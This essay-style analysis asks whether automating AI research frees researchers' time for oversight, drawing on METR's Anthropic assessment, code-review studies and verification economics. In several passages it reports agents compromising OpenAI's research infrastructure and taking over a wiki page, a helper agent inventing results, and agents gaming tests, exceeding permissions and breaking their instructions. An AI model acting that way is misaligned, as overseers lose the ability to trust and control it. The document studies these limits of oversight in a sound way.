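All the figures in OpenAI's report and Anthropic's index come from the companies themselves. Neither company publishes how many hours its researchers spend writing code, directing agents, reviewing their output and planning, and no other leading laboratory seems to do so. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Neither that share nor Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code measures how people spend their time.

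OpenAI's documented safety and alignment workweeks rose by 77% between January and September 2026. This figure comes closest to showing how researchers divide their time, because it is based on time worked. It would show a shift towards safety only if time spent on other work grew by less than 77%. Suppose a laboratory had 100 workweeks of safety research and 900 of other research. If safety rises to 177 and the rest to 1,593, safety still has 10% of the total. More safety work also isn't evidence that automation freed anyone's time, because a company can hire people or transfer them from other teams.

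The missing table could be as short as three rows, showing researchers' weekly hours in January and August. For example, the hours might fall from 15 to 4 for writing code, and rise from 3 to 9 for directing agents and from 4 to 7 for reviewing code. Of the 11 hours freed from coding, 6 would have gone to directing agents, 3 to review and 2 to something else. The table wouldn't show whether people were reviewing for speed or for safety, but it would do more to settle premise 2 than any number OpenAI or Anthropic has released so far.

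### An outside look at Anthropic

The first detailed outside check came in November. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they looked at staffing data, staff surveys, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

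Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

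METR set out to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of this was due to AI. A doubled pace doesn't prove that researchers spent their freed hours on capabilities. In the earlier two-task model, a researcher whose capability work becomes four times as productive gets 2.5 times as much of it done even if she moves 12 hours a week to oversight. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast while its researchers spend more time on oversight, less time or the same amount.

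METR also collected new staff estimates from informal Slack polls and interviews. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If they were doing their old work 12 times as fast, a 40-hour week would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and a saving that large would be hard to miss. The twelvefold figure applies only to the newest model, whereas the 1.9 covers a whole year, so the two needn't match. But in METR's earlier trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a good reason not to treat the polls as a measure of time saved.

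Anthropic's right to redact anything that wasn't already public limited the assessment's independence. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would have given other developers a road map. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

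McCandlish's concern is serious for details of training methods, but much weaker for figures on how many hours researchers spend on each activity. A competitor would learn little about building a better model by finding out that Anthropic's researchers spend seven hours a week on code review.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.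 Anthropic's public account was therefore incomplete on a question the company had studied closely, and outsiders have even less information about how its staff spend their time.

### What moved people after the summer's incidents

The clearest shifts of staff towards oversight in 2026 followed failures. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Kahn describes an episode in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki, and OpenAI failed to disclose it. Anthropic also had incidents. Bodkin and colleagues note that the high-profile cases at both companies involved unreleased models, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered them.

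On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its sealed-off software environments for training. It later restored the service with many new restrictions. During the two-week training pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of the training. Some of the paused work restarted under tighter controls, while the rest remained on hold.

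At least some of the labour for this came from work that OpenAI had stopped. A researcher who couldn't train the newest model had time to rebuild her test environment, whether or not agents had made her faster at coding. Others rebuilt theirs because their experiments would not run again otherwise. Managers had made the alternatives unavailable, so this differs from researchers choosing to spend free time checking their agents' work.

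Automation may still have contributed. The median researcher's use of agents rose about fourfold between early July and late August, while OpenAI was repairing its defences. Agents could have written much of the new monitoring software, reducing the hours people spent on it. Or researchers might have used agents to keep other projects going while they dealt with the new restrictions themselves. OpenAI doesn't report what the extra agent time was for, so outsiders can't tell how much of the safety work it supported.

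Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At 40 hours each, that is 6,000 hours a week. If automation frees 12 hours of each engineer's week, as in the earlier example, 500 engineers would have to give all their freed time to supply as much labour. To pool those scattered hours, a company has to reorganise so that some engineers take over the projects of colleagues who move to other teams.

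If the remaining engineers used agents to deliver everything the 150 would have delivered, automation freed the 6,000 hours. If Anthropic postponed or cancelled products, the hours came from product work. Both could easily have happened, since a manager will release an engineer more readily when agents can cover some of her tasks. Without figures on delayed projects or on the hours of the people who stayed, the transfer can't count as evidence that automation frees time for oversight.

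Some of the 6,000 hours may also have gone to work other than oversight. Security engineers who limit what an agent can access are building controls on it. But reliability work often means keeping a service running for customers, and privacy work often means protecting their data. Both can help contain agents, but a company would need much of this work even if it did no AI research. The engineers had also been working on products, so they may have known little about how Anthropic trains its models and needed time to learn before they could judge an agent's changes to the training code.

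These moves show that a laboratory can find people for oversight quickly when it has a strong enough reason. Some of the extra demand for oversight should outlast the emergency, because OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout its training. But when training resumed, the researchers freed by the pause went back to their experiments and had to fit any lasting increase in oversight into the same working week.

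## How automation changes the demand for oversight

Premise 4 is that the demand for oversight won't grow by more than the hours supplied. Chan and colleagues list forces that could raise or lower demand, but they argue only that these are possible and don't measure them. The forces are easier to compare if we split demand into the number of outputs agents produce, the chance that each is flawed, the harm a flaw does and the time a check takes.

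### When a check pays

A laboratory that checked everything would waste a lot of time. A check is worth making if

chance of a flaw × chance of catching it × harm avoided > cost of the reviewer's time.

Oversight demand, in hours, is then the number of outputs worth checking multiplied by the time each check takes.

Suppose a code change has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, a half-hour review catches 60% of flaws, and catching one avoids $2,000 of harm. On average, a review avoids $120 of harm. If an hour of the reviewer's time is worth $200, the review costs $100, so it is worth doing. For a change that could ruin a $1 million training run, the same review would be worth doing even if only one change in 5,000 were flawed.

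A laboratory that counts only the 15% of harm it bears itself, as in the earlier example, would value the first check at $18 and skip it. Agents can also make the reviewer more productive at capability work. Each hour of review then means giving up more research, so fewer checks are worthwhile even though the changes are no safer.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a fuller version of this rule for a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. If she catches an error, she has to redo the task, which takes time and may also fail, so catching an error avoids less harm than the error would have caused. In the model, a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from doing a task by hand to handing it over unchecked. A more capable AI can also lower the quality of a poor checker's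 work, because she hands over tasks she would have done better herself.

The code example has a similar tipping point. The half-hour check is no longer worth the time once the chance of a flaw drops below about 8.3%. If the agents improve slightly and the chance falls from 8.4% to 8.2%, the team goes from checking every change to checking none. The number of flawed changes that reach the codebase then more than doubles, from 34 to 82 per 1,000.

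Reviewers may also catch far fewer than 60% of flaws. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's work on 38 medical cases. Working alone, the clinician got every label right in 45% of cases, compared with 40% with an AI's help and 37% for the AI alone. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. If their model is right, the clinician spent over 90% of that shorter time checking but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. This example covers only one person, but it illustrates that time spent checking can be a poor measure of how many errors someone catches.

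### Eight times as many changes

Suppose a team of ten people produces 50 code changes a week, and each change takes 30 minutes to review. Review takes 25 of their 400 working hours. With agents, the team produces 400 changes a week, eight times as many. Reviewing them all as carefully as before would take 200 hours, or half of everyone's time. If the team still spends 25 hours on review, it can either review one change in eight as carefully as before or spend less than four minutes on every change.

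If each person had 12 free hours, as in the earlier example week, the team could supply 120 of the 175 extra hours, but only if nobody used the free time to produce the extra changes.

More reliable agents only partly offset the growth in the number of changes. If the share of flawed changes falls from 10% to 5% while the total rises from 50 a week to 400, the number of flawed changes still rises from 5 a week to 20. If the team finds the 200 hours for review and reviewers still catch 60% of flaws, 8 flawed changes get through each week, compared with 2 before. To keep the number of flawed changes at 5 a week, the agents would have to cut the error rate to an eighth of its old level.

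With the dollar figures used above, the team wouldn't spend the 200 hours, because at an error rate of 5% each check costs $100 and avoids only $60 of harm. By the rule, demand for oversight would fall to zero. All 20 flawed changes would get through, and the weekly harm would rise tenfold, from $4,000 to $40,000. The extra changes may be worth that much, but the rule treats each flaw as a separate event, so it understates the need for review if flaws make each other worse, or if every agent runs on the same model and makes the same mistake.

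The team can use its review time better if it knows which changes matter. Suppose 40 of the 400 changes affect how a model is trained or what agents may access, and catching a flaw in one of these avoids $50,000 of harm. Each of these checks avoids $1,500 of harm on average, and checking all 40 takes 20 hours, less than the team used to spend on review. So demand for oversight needn't rise eightfold when output does. But someone has to sort the changes correctly, and an agent may hide a dangerous edit in a change that looks trivial.

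In the two-task model's hopeful case, with an elasticity σ of 0.5, a fourfold gain in the productivity of capability work raises oversight from 8 hours to 13.3, or from 20% of the week to 33%. But the researcher also completes 3.3 times as much capability work, so each unit of that work gets half as much oversight as before.

More generally, if capability work becomes *g* times as productive and oversight doesn't speed up, oversight per unit of output changes by a factor of

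*g*^(−σ).

When *g* is 4, it falls to a quarter if σ is 1 and to a sixteenth if σ is 2. It stays nearly constant only if σ is close to zero.

Suppose the researcher's original 8 hours of oversight were exactly enough. If each unit of work needs as much oversight as before, she now needs 26.7 hours but spends only 13.3. Those 13.3 hours are enough only if each unit now needs no more than half as much oversight. Her time sheet would show a clear shift towards oversight whether or not she was doing enough of it.

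### When the engineering works and the research fails

Code changes are fairly easy to check because a reviewer can often run them and see what happens, but research findings can take much longer to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data.

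The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not look up their answers. These researchers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. For example, after a few signals failed to detect unfamiliar data, one agent concluded that no such signal would work.

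Automatic tests of the code would not have caught these flaws, since the code ran and the agents reported its results honestly. Finding them required people who knew the question well, and Kirgis and colleagues say such grading takes days. At $200 an hour, a review lasting two working days would cost $3,200. That is more than twice the cost of running the model, since neither agent used half of its $3,000 credit, though the GPUs cost extra. Ten such agents working without a break would produce nearly 12 papers a week, enough to occupy almost five full-time reviewers.

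The agents consulted an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in up to fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

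Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same failures, and they plan to test newer models.

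It is also unclear how much of the work at leading laboratories resembles these open-ended questions. If most of it consists of improving a well-defined score, such as the speed of a training run, checking it could take much less effort.

### Forces that lower demand

Agents that make fewer mistakes need less review, and if they became reliable enough, people could stop checking most of their work. Programmers already trust compilers to translate their code into machine instructions, and rarely read the output. Chan and colleagues use higher-level programming languages as an analogy for how AI might help people control more complex systems, and note that compiler bugs are rare but can be subtle.

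The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were more honest than many people had expected, but they were far less reliable than that. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check, caught all five. In one run, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files.

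Logs can make research faster to check. Both agents left a complete record of their work, including code to reproduce every result, which few human researchers do. But a long record doesn't help much if the important parts are hard to find, and one grader complained that it was impossible to separate them from the noise quickly. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) treats the design of research outputs as a way to reduce the work of checking them.

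Making checks cheaper can increase the hours spent on oversight. If better logs cut the review of a code change from 30 minutes to 10, each check costs about $33. At an error rate of 5%, it avoids $60 of harm, so reviewing all 400 changes becomes worthwhile again and the team's review time rises from zero to 67 hours a week. People seem to respond in a similar way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more in checking an AI's output when it took less effort or when they were more aware of the consequences of an error.

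Automatic tests can replace human checks altogether, but only for some kinds of work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good automatic checker: it accepts only what is true, it takes far less effort than producing the work, and a system trained to fool it can't do so. According to the paper, these checkers exist today only in formal domains such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Other checkers, including human raters and AI judges, fail the last condition when a system optimises hard enough against them.

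In one of the paper's simulations, a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality chose the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096. On average, that candidate achieved only half the improvement of the one a perfect checker would have chosen. A laboratory could use a checker like this to discard bad candidates, but someone would still have to look at the one it picks.

### Forces that raise demand

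Automation raises the demand for oversight most clearly by producing more work to review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report by the news site InfoQ that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week for its live systems. If each took half an hour to review, a week's changes would take 650 hours, or about 16 people working full time. The number of changes doesn't show how carefully anyone reads them or how many flaws get through.

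A better generator can produce many more results with little extra effort, but even a better checker has to examine them one at a time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* therefore argues that more capable AI alone won't let checking keep up with generation. The argument is strongest for complex scientific claims, which are hard to divide among many checkers.

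When agents work faster, people have less time to step in. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours and never revised its approach again, though it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. A supervisor who checked once a day could easily have seen the work only after the most important decision had been made. Checking more often would take more of her time, even if the agents produced no more papers.

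Misbehaviour affects two terms of the rule. An agent that games a test or exceeds its permissions raises the chance of a flaw, and if it hides this, it also lowers the chance that someone will notice. The summer's incidents show that this can happen outside an experiment. A milder problem appeared in both NeurIPS runs, where the agents acknowledged rules about time and paper length early on and later broke them. If agents forget their instructions during a long project, someone has to keep checking that the agents follow them.

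Higher stakes make more checks worthwhile. Chan and colleagues suggest that faster progress could make each research decision more consequential, because the decision to develop the next model might bring a larger jump in capabilities. METR's estimate that benchmark scores at Anthropic have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before is some indirect evidence for this. If the estimate is right, the gap in scores between two models released the same number of months apart is now almost twice as large. Nobody has measured how much more harm a flawed decision would do.

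In the code example, doubling the harm would cancel the benefit of halving the error rate. Each check would again avoid $120 of harm and cost $100, so all 400 changes would be worth reviewing, and the team would need the full 200 hours.

### Verification as the limit on growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the cost of verifying it will become the main limit on growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

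cost to verify = wage × feedback time / expertise,

where feedback time is how long the truth takes to emerge. This may be milliseconds for an error that a compiler detects and years for an investment in a start-up.

Firms automate a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. Suppose they can afford to verify AI's work on 40% of all tasks. If AI is cheaper than people for 20% of tasks, firms may be able to verify everything they automate. If it becomes cheaper for 90%, at least half of all tasks will be cheaper to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect competition to push firms into it.

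AI research includes tasks at both ends of this range. An engineer can find out in minutes whether new code makes training faster, but she may need a large training run to learn whether a new design still works at scale. If a change to the training process makes a model deceptive, people may not notice until long after the model is released.

Verification might also become more expensive. In the simplified version of the model, people build expertise through practice, so halving their practice eventually halves their expertise and doubles the cost of each check if wages stay the same. Experts' comments and corrections can also become training data for agents. An hour of oversight may therefore help agents take on more work and increase later demand for oversight. The earlier break-even condition did not include this effect.

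The model partly supports premise 2. It assumes that verified agents can fully replace people in measurable work, but that people must still do the steering and checking. Suppose a team initially spends a fifth of its time on steering and checking, and always divides its hours to maximise labour as the model calculates it. That share rises to half once verified agents supply 1.5 times the team's total hours of labour, and to all of its time once they supply four times the team's total hours.

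These results depend on strong assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages, the budget for verification and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that people must do the checking that matters. If firms use AI to check AI, the model adds a large penalty for blind spots that the two systems share. Catalini and colleagues assume the size of this penalty rather than estimate it, and the case for a lasting human bottleneck would be much weaker if the penalty were small.

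Verification may also be expensive now because few companies have invested in making it cheaper. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms combine AI services, says that if verification costs are high only because evaluation tools are lacking, they should hold back adoption less as those tools improve. Catalini and colleagues agree that tools can help, and MIT Sloan reports that Catalini recommends investing in them. The disagreement is over how much tools can shorten the wait for results that take months or years to appear.

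More spending on verification also may not always make people better off. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents can divert computing power from useful work, for example to game a test. Diversion makes useful AI work scarcer, so the remaining work earns more at the margin, which gives agents a reason to return to it. If every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. In this model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off.

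Pinter's result requires agents to care about the firm's profits as well as their test scores. An agent trying to pass a test during training has no obvious reason to respond to wages in this way, so a laboratory shouldn't count on market prices to reduce its need for oversight.

For a laboratory, a more serious problem with the verification-cost argument is that its core equations leave out volume. In them, whether firms can verify a task depends on the cost of one check, regardless of how many checks people have time to make. If agents did a verifiable task twice as often, the amount of verified work would double without anyone spending another hour on it. By this standard, the team's 400 code changes are as verifiable as its original 50. Catalini and colleagues say that a shortage of good verifiers could raise their wages and therefore the cost of each check, but the team in the example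 would run out of hours even if its reviewers' pay never changed.

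## Whether people can still review and understand the work

Premise 3 is that an hour of oversight provides as much control as it did before automation. The earlier code-review example relied on this premise, because its reviewers caught 60% of flaws in half an hour no matter who wrote the code. Nobody seems to have published such a catch rate for an AI laboratory, so the evidence is indirect. It gives some reason to think that an hour of reading code provides less control than it used to, but it is less clear about other kinds of oversight.

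### Why an hour of review may buy less

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators learn how a plant behaves by running it. Once they only watch, their skill fades, and they get even less practice if the machine is more reliable. They need that skill most when something unusual has happened.

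Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant bring skills from the days of manual control, which their successors won't have. She also noticed that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person can't check that decision as it happens. Bodkin and colleagues cite her paper in arguing that people are losing control of automated AI research.

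An engineer who writes a training script by hand knows why each part is there and can explain it to a reviewer. If an agent writes the script, neither the engineer nor the reviewer knows why each part is there until someone reads the code closely, so the review has to supply the understanding that used to come from writing it. Even when people wrote all the code, reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge, according to a 2013 study that Bodkin and colleagues cite.

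If one change in ten is flawed, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who spends half an hour on each change and catches 60% of the flaws finds a flaw about every 8 hours. If unfamiliar code takes her 40 minutes per change and she catches 45% of the flaws, she finds one about every 15 hours. Her team would need almost 1.8 times as many hours of review to catch as many flaws as before.

Having more changes to review does not necessarily make each hour of review less effective. If the reviewer hurries through four changes an hour, she will probably miss a larger share of the flaws, but she will still find more flaws per hour as long as she catches over 30% of them. More changes therefore mostly add to the demand for oversight, which is premise 4. They weaken premise 3 only if she becomes so rushed or tired that her catch rate falls faster than her speed rises.

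### What reviewers do when code multiplies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review under this kind of pressure at a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. It covers 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on how much its developers could use commercial AI tools.

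It took ten months to reach the goal. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the output of the 564 developers with at least three active months before and after each adopted AI. They used coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a reference. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

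Across the company, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

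These shares overstate the decline in careful review and understate the growth in unreviewed code. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares apply to the same two periods, people commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

Reviewers commented on more changes in total, but mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. It looks as though people had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and dealt with the extra work by approving it quickly. Towards the end of the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

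The company's records don't include the hours that people spent on review, so they provide only indirect evidence on premise 3. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more comments from people, but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed more time to understand this code, or the changes may have been harder in ways that the adjustment missed. Waiting in a queue would also lengthen the time to merge without taking any of the reviewer's attention.

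Reduced human review did no visible harm. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. The study also cites a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble maintaining code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

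Perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. But the company's measures cover only flaws that someone noticed fairly soon. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The measures would be even less useful for finding a change that quietly gave an agent access it shouldn't have, since people undo a change only when they see a problem in it.

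### What a missing comment means

Open-source AI projects show a milder version of the same decline. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

People reviewed close to 80% of ordinary changes throughout. The share was usually lower for changes with traces of AI use, at about 70% in the spring of 2026. This gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few very busy projects probably explain it. The share that people reviewed fell much more for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026. Part of this fall comes from projects that entered the data later, because people still reviewed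 44% of such changes that June in projects active throughout the study.

Review comments fell sharply for both AI-assisted and other changes. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.4 on AI-assisted changes and 1.8 on other changes, or 36% and 46% of the old rate.

Longer changes account for most of this fall. Based on the study's monthly totals, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 770 with traces of AI and 600 without. Reviewers left about 1.5 comments per change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not the change showed traces of AI. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, while changes became 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. A few very large changes can raise the average length, and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read closely.

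Reviewers may write fewer comments and still understand the code as well as before. An AI reviewer may already have dealt with the small points of style that people used to mention. A reviewer who is confused by a function can ask her own AI assistant to explain it instead of leaving a comment. People also write comments to teach their colleagues, which they have less reason to do if an agent will make the correction. On the other hand, someone who hasn't read the code can paste in comments written by an AI. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such measures can't prove that understanding has improved or declined, and treat them as signs of where to look.

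The timing also makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI. In October 2025, only about 3% of merged changes showed traces of AI, but the comment rate on changes without those traces had already fallen to 72% of its early level. Some of these changes were surely written by AI, because the detection methods miss code that developers paste in or commit under their own names. The mix of projects had also changed, but the decline is nearly as large in the 332 projects that were active throughout.

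Review at AI laboratories could be better or worse than in these projects. Open-source maintainers often review strangers' work, while laboratory staff can discuss a change in person and may understand it well without writing anything down. But reviewers in a laboratory are probably under much more pressure. The median regular contributor in the study submitted 2.8 times as much code in the spring of 2026 as in early 2024, whereas Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024. By the end of the study, only 17% of changes submitted to the open-source projects showed traces of AI use.

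The company that He and colleagues studied is closer to a laboratory in this respect, since about 90% of its changes had the AI label by the end. But its developers build customer-support software and can often see within days whether a feature works, whereas a mistake in a training experiment may produce only a slightly wrong number.

### Losing practice, or never getting it

Bainbridge's point about successors has some experimental support from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar code. They recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each developer built two small features with Trio and then took a quiz on it. Only a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant while building.

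Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). Developers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes, or 30% of the time allowed, writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which reviewers of agent-written code also have to do. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and resolving them alone.

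Quiz scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or debug their code and averaged less than 40%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and averaged at least 65%. Two people in this second group had the AI write the code, as the people who delegated everything did, but then questioned it until they understood the result.

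*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment establishes only the average effect of having AI. The comparison between styles of use is descriptive, since better programmers may have chosen to ask better questions.

The trial measured whether people gain a new skill, so it doesn't show whether experienced people lose one they already have. A researcher who spent ten years writing training code by hand may keep her judgement for a long time. The worry is greater for someone who joined a laboratory in 2026 and has always worked with agents. The quiz also came right after the task, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. The developers used an assistant in a side panel rather than an agent that does the whole job. Anthropic expects agents to have a stronger effect, but this trial didn't test that.

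Anthropic's staff seem to use AI for the activities that would give them practice. In its 2025 staff survey, Anthropic found that they most often used Claude to fix errors and to learn about the company's code. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that the study also found concern about fading skills. These worries are self-reported and don't show that skills have declined. In the trial, people who asked for explanations tended to score well, so using Claude to learn about code could even help.

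A laboratory can probably protect these skills, but only by using some of the freed time. In the trial, people who asked the AI to explain its code learned more than those who just delegated, but they took longer. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who has 12 free hours a week, spends 3 of them working through agents' code until she can explain it. She keeps the ability to review well and has 9 hours left. If she skips this, she keeps all 12 hours for now but may get less out of each hour of oversight later.

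### From approving each step to stepping in

People who direct agents can oversee them without reading all their code, and experienced users seem to change how they oversee them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

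Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching, and argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving every action.

That is a fair argument for premise 3. Spending an hour approving hundreds of harmless commands gives a user very little control, and people who do it soon stop paying attention. Spending that hour watching for the few moments when an agent goes wrong could give the user more control. However, the people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who started, and they may have been more skilled or more trusting from the beginning.

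The reasons for the interruptions are less reassuring. When Claude classified a large sample of them, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anyone waiting for a result would notice these problems. None of the common reasons was that the agent had misled the user or used access it shouldn't have, which a user who isn't reading the code might not notice.

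People were also less involved in harder work. In a separate sample from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. These figures come from Claude's judgement of each action, and a person may have checked the finished work later without Anthropic seeing it.

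At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the better agent needed less correction, which would mean no loss of control, or because they were looking less closely at its work.

Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models do. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said people there now have little choice but to ask one copy of the model Astra to read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations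 earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they have lost track of what they were doing.

Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal for comprehension audits, in which researchers would have to explain their work without AI help. Remarks from three people can't show what is typical at companies with thousands of staff. But the three work at the laboratories in question, which the open-source data don't cover, and their admissions are unflattering.

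### Working at a higher level

One reply is that a researcher who directs agents is working at a higher level of abstraction, and has no more need to read their code than a programmer has to read a compiler's output. Early programmers wrote assembly language, in which each line stands for a single machine instruction. Compilers then let them write in languages closer to mathematics or English. Programmers lost a skill, but they could build and understand much larger systems.

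Understanding the work matters for oversight only if it helps someone make a better decision, and the code is often the wrong place to look. In the NeurIPS experiment, for example, the agents' code ran but their research was poor. A supervisor with an hour to spare would have done better to question the experimental design than to read the scripts. If agents take over the details and people spend their time on such questions, an hour of oversight could give people more control than before.

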